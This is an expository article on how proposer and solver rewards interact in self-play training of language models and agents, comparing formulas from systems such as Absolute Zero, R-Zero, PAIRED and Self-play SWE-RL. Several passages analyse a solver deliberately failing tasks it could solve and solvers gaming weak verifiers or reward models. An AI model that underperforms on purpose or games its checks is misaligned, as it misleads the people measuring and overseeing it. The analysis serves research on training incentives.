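# Incentives of Proposer and Solver in Self-Play Training

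## How one model sets tasks for another

Asymmetric self-play is a method of training machine-learning systems in which one learner, the proposer, sets tasks and another, the solver, tries to solve them. Many papers use other names for the pair, such as Alice and Bob, teacher and student, or challenger and reasoner. Both learners are trained at the same time. As the solver improves, old tasks become easy, and the proposer is rewarded for setting harder ones instead.

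*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with two simulated agents, Alice and Bob. Alice moves through a small world, opening a door or switching off a light, and Bob must then undo or repeat what she did. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the method to a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranged objects on a table, and the final arrangement became Bob's goal. Most work since 2025 uses language models. Self-play is attractive for them because good problems written by people are scarce, and a fixed collection of problems does not get harder as the model improves.

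### One round of training

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a widely copied version whose tasks are short Python programs. One of its three task types gives the solver a program and an input and asks for the output. (The others ask for a missing input or a missing program.) The proposer's prompt contains six earlier tasks and a request for something different. Suppose it writes this:

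```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += i * x
        else:
            total -= x
    return total

f([3, 4, 7, 10, 2])
```

The proposer supplies only the program and the input. A task filter, which decides which proposals the system may train on, then runs the code. In Absolute Zero, the program must finish without an error, return a value, and give the same result when run a second time. It also must not use any forbidden modules, which include those for random numbers and the clock. This program passes, and the interpreter's result, 32, becomes the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't need to be able to solve its own task.

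Absolute Zero stores every task of this type that passes the validity filter, even if the proposer received no reward for it. Later rounds use stored tasks as examples and sometimes as training problems.

Next the solver attempts the task several times, for example eight. Two attempts give the correct answer, 32. The other six are wrong, perhaps because they count list positions from one instead of zero, which gives 48. A verifier, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, compares each answer with the stored one. The solve rate *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, here 2/8, or 0.25. In the simplest scheme, the solver receives a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one, and the proposer receives a single reward for the whole task. The proposer's reward usually rises as *s* falls, but is zero if every attempt fails. Training then updates both roles,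 and the next round begins. *CompassPlay* (2026), a recent variant, describes the same loop in general form, with either a Python executor or the compiler for the proof language Lean as the verifier.

Much depends on that verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that unit tests, the usual check on code, cover only some cases, so a solver can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. The paper instead uses formal verification, which accepts a program only with a proof that it meets its specification on every permitted input. R-Zero is at the other extreme. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as marking answers against the solver's own majority vote, so *s* measures agreement, and a solver that consistently gives the same wrong answer scores well.

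### How a reward changes a network

Reinforcement learning trains a network from scores. Nobody has to show it a model answer: it produces an output, receives a number, and training adjusts its weights so that outputs with high numbers become more likely. Policy gradient is the standard way of making that adjustment. The "policy" is the network seen as a set of probabilities over possible outputs. For each output *y* that the network produced in response to a prompt *x*, the method works out which small change to the weights θ would make *y* more probable, and takes a step of a size set by the reward *r* minus a baseline *b*:

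$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training makes an output more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when its reward is below it. The output is an answer for the solver and the text of a task for the proposer.

Many recent systems compute the baseline from the attempts themselves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common such method, subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task. In the Python example the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. GRPO then rescales these numbers by their spread. If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every reward would equal the average, every difference would be zero, and the solver would learn nothing from the task on that step.

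Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strong the lesson is in between. If *k* of *G* attempts succeed, the GRPO update points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones, with a multiplier of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

If a solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, the standard deviation of its scores (1 for success, 0 for failure) is about 0.43, not far below the maximum of 0.5, which occurs when half the attempts succeed. The square of the standard deviation is an estimate, from a handful of attempts, of what *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability that any one attempt succeeds.

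With eight attempts, the solve rate is only a rough estimate of *p*. At *p* = 0.25, the solver fails all eight attempts about one time in ten, which makes a good task look impossible. At *p* = 0.05, this happens about two times in three. Bay and Yearick give the chance that *G* attempts all succeed or all fail as *p*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of such wasted groups at 44% for groups of eight.

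A prompt that goes unsolved on one training step may still be solved on another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts gave GRPO a usable training signal. The hard group still did so on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

The rule also fails for some training methods. Absolute Zero compares a solver's attempt with the average for that task type across the whole batch, so a wrong answer to an impossible task still falls below the baseline and becomes a little less likely. The solver still gets no correct answer to learn from. Wilf and colleagues drop the comparison and fine-tune the solver on verified solutions, so a task solved every time can still contribute an example.

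### Competition, cooperation and the pair total

Game theory sorts situations by how the players' rewards relate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines a cooperative setting as one in which the agents share one reward. In a competitive setting, their rewards sum to zero. A slightly wider term for the competitive case is constant-sum, which means that the two rewards always add up to the same number, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Whether that number is 0 or 1 doesn't change how anyone should play. In a general-sum game, the total can change, and the players may have both shared and opposing interests.

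The relevant sum is the pair total, which is the proposer's reward plus the solver's average reward on the same task. The table shows this total for two tasks under two made-up rules for rewarding the proposer.

| Task | Proposer earns the failure rate, always | Proposer earns the failure rate, but 0 if no attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Solver succeeds half the time | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
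| Solver never succeeds | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

*Each cell shows proposer + solver = pair total.*

In the middle column, the rewards are constant-sum, and the proposer earns the most by writing an impossible task. In the right-hand column, both roles earn nothing from an impossible task, so they share an interest in avoiding it. Their interests still conflict over how hard the solvable tasks should be. If the success rate falls from a half to a quarter, the solver's reward falls by 0.25 and the proposer's rises by the same amount.

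Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, warn against ranking outcomes by the sum of the players' utilities, because each player's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 may change which outcome has the highest total, although it gives neither player a reason to act differently. In self-play, the designers choose the scales. Zhao and colleagues' objective for Absolute Zero adds the proposer's and solver's rewards, with a coefficient λ on the solver's share, so the choice of λ affects which outcomes have the highest total.

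Chess, the familiar example of self-play, is a misleading model for training in which one model sets tasks for another. Both chess players want to win, and only one of them can. They also do the same job, so a program that plays both sides practises a single skill. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that two-player zero-sum games give the players no opportunity to learn to cooperate. A chess program has nothing to gain overall by letting its copy win.

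The proposer and solver do different jobs, and designers choose the rewards for both, so the relationship can be almost anything from rivalry to partnership. Plappert and colleagues reward the proposer, Alice, when the solver, Bob, fails. They contrast this with hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one policy also sets goals for another but is rewarded for performance on the overall task, so it does best by setting goals that help with that task.

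### Two ways of going easy

If the total of the two rewards can change, one role might help the other by going easy. A proposer goes easy by setting easier tasks than it could, and a solver by failing tasks it could solve, in a way that raises the other role's reward. If the program above were replaced with one that returns the length of the list, all eight attempts would probably succeed. When a solver goes easy, the task looks harder than it is, which benefits a proposer whose reward rises with failure. If the solver in the example replaced one of its two correct answers with a wrong one, *s* would drop from 0.25 to 0.125. The solver need not plan this. It is enough that its policy succeeds less often than the same network could, and that the proposer's reward goes up as a result.

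It is easy to run together three questions about such behaviour:

- Does it raise the reward of the role that does it?
- Does it raise the pair total?
- Does training reinforce it?

A choice can be good for a pair but bad for the individual who makes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

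The payoff table does not show which behaviors training will reinforce. Policy gradient strengthens sampled outputs that scored above the baseline, rather than comparing all possible outcomes and choosing the best. A deliberately wrong answer scores 0 for the solver, and any extra reward it brings the proposer is credited to the text of the task, which was written before the answer. Training could therefore weaken a behavior even if it raises the pair's total reward. A behavior that never appears among the sampled outputs gets no reinforcement, however much reward it would earn.

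Some systems avoid part of this problem. In the system by Wilf and colleagues, the proposer receives no reward. It is given example problems labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's current pass rate, and is asked for a new problem at a chosen level.

### One network or two

Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe Alice and Bob as two versions of the same agent, but where they use neural networks, the two have the same architecture and different parameters. The robot version also trains two independent policies. Yu and colleagues start their challenger and solver as copies of one pretrained language model, then update each separately on its own reward.

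Absolute Zero trains one network in both roles, using a different prompt for each, and updates it with the rewards from both. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does the same for optimisation problems. It gives a reason beyond efficiency for sharing weights, which is that practice at writing valid problems improves the model's solving, and vice versa. CompassPlay uses one shared model in its coding experiments and separate proposer and solver models for theorem proving in Lean.

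The question about copies matters most when the proposer and solver share weights. If a solver with its own separate network fails on purpose, it gives up reward to benefit the other network. With shared weights, the same network loses reward as solver and gains it as proposer, so it may seem that it should be indifferent to which role earns the reward, as long as the total rises. Separate networks that start as copies raise a milder concern, because two nearly identical policies might fall into matching habits even though neither earns anything from the other's success.

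## What the reward formulas pay each role

If the proposer's and solver's reward formulas are constant-sum, their combined reward is fixed, so they can't increase it by going easy on each other. Otherwise, how much they could gain depends on which tasks give the highest combined reward.

Most designs reward the proposer when the solver fails, then add something to discourage impossible tasks. The proposer and solver's shared interest usually comes from that addition.

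### Rewards that are exact opposites

The simplest rule gives the proposer the solver's reward with a minus sign. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) applies it to a teacher network that picks tasks for a student network in grid mazes and Minecraft-like worlds. The student's reward is its return, the total it collects during the task, with later rewards counting for less. The teacher receives minus that return, so the two rewards sum to zero on every task. The teacher also gets a small bonus for spreading its choices over many tasks, regardless of how well the student does. Because the teacher picks from a fixed list, it can choose the hardest task on the list but can't invent an impossible one.

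In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a single model to write instructions as the challenger and answer them as the solver. A reward model, a separate network trained to score answers, evaluates each attempt. The solver receives that score, and the challenger receives −*V*, where *V* is the solver's average score on that instruction, so the total is again zero. The challenger can write any task, including a meaningless one, so a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages gibberish. Self-play still broke down in some experiments. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most queries in Python, whether or not that helped.

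To prevent this, a frozen copy of the original model grades each exchange for quality, from 0 to 7. The solver's reward goes up by the grade, and the challenger's goes up by the average grade *Q*. The pair total becomes

$$(-V + Q) + (V + Q) = 2Q.$$

When the two rewards are added, *V*, which the roles compete over, cancels out, and the quality grade *Q* counts twice. The challenger now gains from a harder instruction only if *V* falls by more than *Q* does. Suppose a harder instruction lowers *V* by 1. If it also lowers *Q* by 0.5, the challenger gains 0.5 and the solver loses 1.5. If it lowers *Q* by 2, both roles lose, the challenger by 1 and the solver by 3.

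The grading prompt makes the second case plausible. Only two of its seven points concern the instruction: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the wording is clear and specific. The other five concern the answer, including whether it is useful, well organised and likely to please the user. The quality grade discourages nonsense, but on paper it also encourages easy instructions, because a challenger can raise its own reward by asking for things the solver already does well.

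*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer and solver strictly opposed rewards and relies on a task filter for cooperation. One model plays both roles. As proposer, it starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches Wikipedia for related facts, and writes a question that leads to that answer. As solver, it has to find the answer through its own searches. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the proposer receives 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate. The proposer's reward and the solver's average reward always add up to 1, so an unanswerable question would give the proposer the maximum reward.

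The filter is meant to remove such questions. A question counts only if the solver can answer it correctly from the documents the proposer found, without searching. Lu and colleagues call this cooperation because the proposer must supply evidence good enough for the solver to use. They found that training on the cooperative and competitive objectives together was inefficient, so they discard questions that fail the check and draw new ones until the batch is full. Neither role gets a reward when a question passes the check, and the proposer gets no penalty when one fails.

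The check also leaves a loophole. If the proposer has read five biographies, it can ask which person was born first. The solver can't work out the answer without the biographies, because the question doesn't name the five people, but the question is easy to answer with them. Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated documents into the check, which makes the question ambiguous there too. Every question that passes the check earns the proposer and solver the same combined reward.

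### Tasks the proposer has already carried out

Alice and Bob, the agents in the earliest system, need no such filter. In the version where the world resets and Bob must repeat what Alice did, her own actions are a solution. (The version where he must undo it needs a world in which actions can be reversed.) Sukhbaatar and colleagues base both rewards on time. If Alice takes *t*<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob takes *t*<sub>B</sub>, then

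$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B,$$

where γ is a scale factor. Alice earns the number of extra steps that Bob needs, and nothing if he is as fast as she was. If Bob takes longer than Alice, the two *t*<sub>B</sub> terms cancel and leave −*t*<sub>A</sub>. If he doesn't, Alice's reward is zero and the sum is −*t*<sub>B</sub>. Either way,

$$R_A + R_B = -\gamma \min(t_A, t_B).$$

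Take γ = 1 and suppose that Alice used five steps.

| Bob's steps | Alice | Bob | Pair total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | −12 | −5 |
| 8 | 3 | −8 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

When Bob improves from 12 steps to 8, his reward rises by exactly as much as Alice's falls. Their rewards stop conflicting once he matches her time, because hers can't fall below zero. Any further steps he saves leave her reward unchanged and raise the total.

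Alice's own steps also lower her reward. If Bob's time stays at 12 and she finishes in three steps instead of five, her reward rises from 7 to 9, his stays the same, and the total rises from −5 to −3. A short task also suits Bob, because he can finish it quickly once he has learned how. The highest possible total is zero, which the pair would reach if Alice stopped without doing anything, however long Bob then took, because each step he took would lower his reward by 1 and raise hers by the same amount.

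The rule for failure makes long tasks even less attractive to Alice. If Bob runs out of time, his time counts as the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. With a limit of 30 steps, a five-step task that Bob fails gives him −25 and Alice 20. A ten-step task that he fails gives him −20 and Alice 10, so each extra step she takes lowers her reward by two points and his penalty by one. If Alice uses more than half the episode, she earns nothing whether Bob succeeds or not.

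In the robot-arm version, Plappert and colleagues replace time with points. Alice earns 5 if Bob fails and 0 if he succeeds, plus 1 for a valid goal, meaning she moved at least one object and none fell off the table. Bob earns 1 for each object he puts in its target position, loses that point if he moves it away again, and earns another 5 when every object is in place.

With two blocks and a valid goal, the possible outcomes are these:

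- Bob places both blocks. Alice earns 1 and Bob earns 7, for a total of 8.
- Bob places one block and runs out of time. Alice earns 6 and Bob earns 1, for a total of 7.
- Bob places neither. Alice earns 6 and Bob earns 0, for a total of 6.

Alice's and Bob's points always add up to 6 plus the number of blocks in place at the end. They compete for five of these points, which go to Bob if he completes the goal and to Alice if he doesn't. Bob also earns a point for each block he places, and this takes nothing from Alice. The total is therefore highest when the goal has many blocks and Bob places them all. Alice has no reason to set such goals, because Bob gets all the extra points.

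Alice loses 3 points if she leaves objects outside a marked placement area, but she still nets 3 if Bob then fails, compared with 1 for a valid goal that he achieves. Each episode has up to five goals. Once Bob fails one, the system skips his remaining turns and counts them as failures, while Alice keeps setting goals. If all five goals are valid and Bob fails the first without placing a block, Alice earns 30 points and Bob earns none. If he achieves all five, she earns 5 and he earns 35. After his first failure, each valid goal earns Alice 6 points however easy it is, so her incentive to set hard goals applies mostly to the early ones.

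### A second solver for comparison

Some proposers build the whole environment, and no agent has completed it before the solver tries. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies a designer network that lays out mazes. If the designer received the negative of the solver's score, it could do best by walling off the exit. The paper's method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze. If the second agent scores *A* and the solver scores *P*, the designer and the second agent each receive *A* − *P*, and the solver receives *P* − *A*.

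Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for failing. The designer's reward is 0 if both agents fail, as they must in a maze with no way out, and also 0 if both get out. Its reward is 1 only if the second agent gets out and the agent in training does not, which can happen only in a solvable maze. The designer and the second agent receive the same reward, so their interests align fully with each other and conflict with those of the agent in training.

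PAIRED also shows how much a pair total can depend on bookkeeping. Added up as written, the designer's reward and that of the agent in training come to zero in every maze. But the agent in training can't affect *A*, so subtracting *A* from its reward doesn't change how it should act in a given maze. If its reward is simply its own score, *P*, the sum becomes

$$(A - P) + P = A.$$

Under this account, the pair does best in mazes that the second agent handles well, so the two share an interest in solvable mazes. The other account makes them look like pure rivals, even though the best actions in each maze are the same under both.

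In practice, Dennis and colleagues let both agents make several attempts and set the designer's reward to the second agent's best score minus the average score of the agent in training. The designer can therefore get a positive reward even when the two agents are equally good. If each agent succeeds half the time and makes four attempts, the second agent almost always succeeds at least once, and the designer's reward averages about 0.44.

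### No payment for unsolved tasks

Absolute Zero gets a similar effect with one solver. Zhao and colleagues pay the proposer a difficulty reward, which is the failure rate unless every attempt fails:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1. \end{cases}$$

The solver's average reward is *s*, so the two roles' rewards add up to 1 when the solver succeeds at least once and 0 when it never does. The special rule for *s* = 1 makes no difference, because 1 − *s* is already zero there, but the rule for *s* = 0 lowers the proposer's reward from 1 to 0. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, its maximum, for a task the solver gets right once, and nothing for a task the solver never gets right.

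The roles therefore agree on avoiding unsolved tasks and compete over everything else.

This formula is closer to PAIRED than it looks. If a task has true success probability *p* and the solver makes *n* attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

$$1 - p - (1-p)^n.$$

The last term is the probability that every attempt fails, in which case the proposer receives 0 instead of 1. PAIRED's designer has the same expected reward if its two agents are equally good, make *n* attempts each, and score 0 or 1. In Absolute Zero, the solver's own best attempt shows that the task can be solved, which is the second agent's role in PAIRED.

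In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for badly formatted responses and 0.5 for responses that are wrong but well formatted, which may change the total. The 0.5 penalty doesn't quite match their basic formula, which gives a wrong answer 0. If the penalty does apply to the solver's wrong answers, the solver's average reward becomes 1.5*s* − 0.5, and the pair total becomes 0.5 + 0.5*s* for any task that the solver solves at least once. The total is then highest for a task that the solver always gets right.

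Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapt Absolute Zero's reward to software repair. One model first plants a bug in a real code repository and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. The same model then tries to repair the code, usually in eight separate attempts, with the removed tests as its specification. The bug-injector's reward is

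$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks},\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1. \end{cases}$$

The solver earns +1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 for any other attempt, which averages out at 2*s* − 1. For bugs that it repairs some of the time, the pair total is

$$(1 - 1.8s) + (2s - 1) = 0.2s.$$

Wei and colleagues describe the two incentives as opposing, and for these bugs they nearly cancel. If the solver goes from one success in eight to seven, its average reward rises by 1.5 and the injector's falls by 1.35, so the total rises by only 0.15. This increase comes from the 0.8, which the paper calls α. For any α, the total is (1 − α)*s*, so α = 1 would have made the rewards constant-sum for every bug that the solver repairs at least once.

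When the number of successful repairs falls from one to none, the injector's reward drops from 0.775 to −0.8, the solver's from −0.75 to −1, and their total from 0.025 to −1.8. As in Absolute Zero, the special rule for *s* = 1 changes nothing, because the ordinary formula already gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

The pair's total reward and the injector's own reward rank invalid bugs and unsolved valid bugs differently. An invalid bug gives the injector −1 and never reaches the solver, so the total is −1 if the absent solver counts as zero. A valid bug that the solver never repairs gives the injector −0.8, slightly better than an invalid bug, but brings the total down to −1.8. Wei and colleagues chose the milder penalty so that the injector could still learn from valid bugs of the wrong difficulty.

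### Rewards for divided answers

Both of those formulas pay the proposer most when the solver almost always fails. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, aim for the middle instead. Their challenger writes mathematics questions and earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|,$$

which is 1 at a solve rate of one half and falls in a straight line to 0 at either end. Here *s* measures agreement with the solver's own majority vote, and the solver earns 1 for each answer that matches it. The pair total is

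$$\begin{cases} 3s & \text{if } s \le \tfrac{1}{2},\\ 2 - s & \text{if } s \ge \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

Until half the answers match, more agreement raises both rewards, so the challenger and solver have a common interest. Past that point, the challenger's reward falls twice as fast as the solver's average reward rises. The total peaks at 1.5 when half the answers match and falls to 1 when all of them do. A solver that could answer a question correctly every time would therefore raise the total by failing half the time, because it would lose 0.5 and the challenger would gain 1.

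But R-Zero never pools these rewards. The challenger and solver are separate networks that take turns training. The challenger's reward depends on answers from a frozen solver, which receives no reward for them. The solver later trains on new answers to questions where three to seven of ten earlier answers agreed.

The score *s* measures agreement with the most common answer, which at least one answer always matches. Ten different answers therefore still give *s* = 0.1 and a challenger reward of 0.2. If an ambiguous question has two defensible readings and the answers split five to five, the challenger gets the full reward and the question passes the filter, although the solver may have made no mistake under either reading. A separate penalty, applied only to the challenger, discourages repetition. It subtracts from the reward the share of the batch made up by a question and its near-duplicates,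 and the result cannot fall below zero.

The formula was still a standard starting point in October 2026, when *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* used it as the baseline for questions about images. That paper points out that the formula uses the answer the solver voted for and ignores the one the challenger supplied. It also argues that uncertainty measures only how confused the solver is. The paper aims to teach a model to use tools, and a confusing question may not need any.

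The shape of the challenger's reward peak affects the combined reward of challenger and solver. Yu and colleagues compare R-Zero with SPICE, a system that writes questions from documents and takes the correct answers from the text. SPICE rewards the challenger according to how close the variance of the solver's results is to 0.25. If right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the variance is 0.25 when half of them are right. The reward therefore peaks at the same place as R-Zero's, but the peak is rounded instead of sharp. Near a rounded peak, a slightly easier question barely lowers the challenger's reward and still raises the solver's. Their combined reward is 1.5 when the solver is right half the time and rises to about 1.63 when it is right two-thirds of the time.

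*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer the same reward of 1 whenever the solver's answers are mixed, and 0 if they are all the same or all different. The solver again gets 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. When the answers are mixed, the proposer's and solver's rewards add up to 1 + *s*.

With eight answers, the total reward is 1.25 for a question on which two agree and 1.875 for one on which seven agree. The proposer's reward is 1 in both cases, so it can set much easier questions without lowering its own reward, and the solver gains. If all eight answers agree, the proposer's reward drops to 0 and the total drops to 1. Compared with full agreement, one wrong answer lowers the solver's average reward by only 0.125 and raises the proposer's reward by 1.

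For programming tasks in the same paper, the proposer writes five unit tests for each problem. The solver earns the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. Their combined reward is highest, at 1.8, when the program passes four of the five. The proposer could cause this outcome without setting a hard problem. If one of its tests were wrong, a correct program would fail that test and pass the other four, so the proposer would earn its full reward because of its own error.

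### One average or eight attempts

These totals all count the solver's average reward once. But a solver that makes eight attempts receives eight rewards, while the proposer receives one. The two ways of counting give very different totals for Absolute Zero.

| Successes out of 8 | Proposer's reward | Total with solver's average | Total with all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
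| 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 1 | 7.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

If the solver's rewards are averaged over its eight attempts, the pair's total reward is the same for every task solved at least once, so the pair has no incentive to favour one over another. If the rewards are summed instead, the total for such a task is 1 + 7*s, where s is the fraction of attempts solved. A task the solver always gets right then yields more than four times as much as one it gets right once. The proposer's reward for difficulty is at most 0.875, too little to offset the solver's extra reward on easy tasks.

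The appropriate count depends on how the training code weights the two roles. Zhao and colleagues' objective multiplies the solver's expected reward by a coefficient λ, so counting all eight attempts is equivalent to setting λ to 8. Kuba and colleagues average the training loss within each role before adding the two, and multiply the challenger's part by its own coefficient. If the training of a shared network instead weighted every output in the batch equally, each proposed task would count once and its answers would count eight times in total.

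The choice also moves the peak in other systems. In R-Zero, any weight above 2 on the solver's average shifts the highest total from half agreement to full agreement. In the mathematics version of Self-Questioning Language Models, counting all eight answers removes the benefit of a single wrong answer, because the solver loses the 1 point that the proposer gains and the total stays at 8. In Self-play SWE-RL, the total for partly solved bugs rises by 14.2 as *s* goes from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.2 with the average.

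Even with averages, whether the pair appears to favour easy or hard bugs can depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. Wei and colleagues give their solver a reward of +1 or −1. If they had used 1 or 0, as most of the other systems do, the total for partly solved bugs would be 1 − 0.8*s*, and the pair would appear to favour hard bugs over easy ones. But neither role would rank any two bugs differently. Under GRPO, even the solver's training updates would be the same, because GRPO rescales rewards in a way that removes the difference. Shoham and Leyton-Brown warned about this problem with adding utilities.

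Asking which changes would help one role without hurting the other is safer, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The last column of the table below lists these changes for each system. In Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, the clearest example is the step from no successes to one, which raises both rewards. In R-Zero, both rewards rise together over a much wider range, from very low solve rates up to one half. In Language Self-Play, the range depends on the quality grade.

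### The formulas compared

In the table, *s* is the solve rate or, where the solver votes on its own answers, the rate of agreement. The solver's reward is an average over attempts. The table omits penalties for format and repetition.

| System | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Pair total | Changes that help one role without hurting the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* | minus the student's return | return | 0 | None |
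| Search Self-play (Lu and colleagues) | 1 − *s* | *s* | 1 | None, once a question passes the filter |
| Language Self-Play without quality grade (Kuba and colleagues) | −*V* | *V* | 0 | None |
| Language Self-Play with quality grade | −*V* + *Q* | *V* + *Q* | 2*Q* | Higher quality at the same *V* |
| Alice and Bob, timed (Sukhbaatar and colleagues), with γ = 1 | *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>, but at least 0 | −*t*<sub>B</sub> | minus the shorter of the two times | Alice uses fewer steps while Bob's time stays the same; Bob beats Alice's time by more |
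| Robot arm, one valid goal (Plappert and colleagues) | 6 if Bob fails, 1 if he succeeds | 1 per object in place, plus 5 for completion | 6 plus the number of objects in place | Bob places more objects but still fails |
| PAIRED (Dennis and colleagues), with the solver's own score as its reward | *A* − *P* | *P* | *A* | The second agent scores higher and the agent in training scores the same |
| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | 1 − *s*, but 0 at *s* = 0 | *s* | 1, but 0 at *s* = 0 | At least one success instead of none |
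| Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues), valid bugs | 1 − 1.8*s*, but −0.8 at *s* = 0 | 2*s* − 1 | 0.2*s*, but −1.8 at *s* = 0 | Some successes instead of none |
| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | 2*s* up to one half, then 2 − 2*s* | *s* | 3*s* up to one half, then 2 − *s* | More agreement, up to one half |
| SPICE (as given by Yu and colleagues) | rounded peak of 1 at one half | *s* | highest, about 1.63, near two-thirds | More correct answers, up to one half |
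| Self-Questioning Language Models (Chen and colleagues), majority vote | 1 if answers are mixed, otherwise 0 | *s* | 1 + *s* if mixed, 1 if all agree | More agreement, as long as one answer still differs |

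## What a perfectly optimising proposer and solver would do

The reward formulas give each role's reward for a particular task. Predicting which tasks the proposer would settle on is harder, because its reward depends on the solver's skill, which in turn depends on the tasks the solver has trained on. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither role could increase its reward by changing only its own policy. If both roles optimised perfectly and training converged, the result would be such an equilibrium.

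What the solver ends up learning depends on the design of the game. In one idealised game, it learns to do every possible task as fast as anyone could. In others, it stops learning anything useful while the proposer keeps earning its maximum reward.

### Why Bob ends up as fast as possible

Sukhbaatar and colleagues prove the most optimistic result, for the timed game in which Alice earns the number of extra steps that Bob needs. The proof makes these assumptions:

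- The world has a finite number of states, and an action in a given state always has the same result.
- Bob's policy is a table, with a separate entry for each combination of current state and target state.
- Bob either repeats Alice's task after a reset, or undoes it in a world where every move is perfectly reversible.
- Episodes start from random states, and any state can come up.

In such a world there is a fastest policy, which takes the fewest possible steps from any state to any other. Bob can't do better, whatever Alice does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues claim that he uses this policy in every equilibrium.

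They first show that Alice earns nothing in equilibrium. If she earned a positive reward on some task, Bob would be taking longer than she did. He could then raise his reward by switching to the fastest route, which is no slower than hers, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

Now suppose Bob is slow on some task. If Alice ever set it, he could gain by speeding up, so in equilibrium she must never set it. But she could then gain by setting it and taking the fastest route herself, because she would earn a positive reward instead of her current zero. The pair would therefore not be in equilibrium, so Bob must be fast on every task, including those Alice never sets.

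The second step relies on the threat that Alice would exploit any slowness in Bob. Only this threat keeps him fast, because once he is fast on every task, every task earns Alice zero and she may as well stop without doing anything.

The proof also leaves out the time limit, under which Alice earns nothing from a task that takes her half the episode or longer. One of the paper's test worlds is a hallway with 25 positions and a limit of 30 steps. Walking its full length would take Alice 24 steps and leave Bob only 6. She could never profit from his weakness at that walk, so the threat of her exploiting it doesn't force him to learn it.

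Sukhbaatar and colleagues list several limits of their argument. Alice maximises her average reward, so she gains most by finding the single hardest task for Bob and has no incentive to cover the full range of tasks he finds hard. The proof avoids this problem by assuming she can switch immediately to any task where he is weak. Policy gradient makes only small changes based on tasks she has tried, so under such updates the guarantee covers only the tasks she sets with positive probability. There is no guarantee if neural networks replace the tables.

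A different problem arises when actions are hard to undo. Suppose Alice can slide down a slope in 3 steps and the quickest way back up takes 20. If Bob must undo what she did, she earns 17 every time, even when he plays perfectly. She can keep setting that task, and Bob need not be fast at any other. This is an equilibrium even if both can change their policies freely.

Something similar happened when Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a simulated swimming worm. Alice developed a preferred direction, so she mostly taught Bob to swim that way. The researchers suggest using several Alices, with a penalty that stops them from adopting the same policy. David Held and colleagues argued in 2017 that the method was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that this analysis relies on Bob's policy suddenly jumping relative to Alice's, which they think is unlikely in practice.

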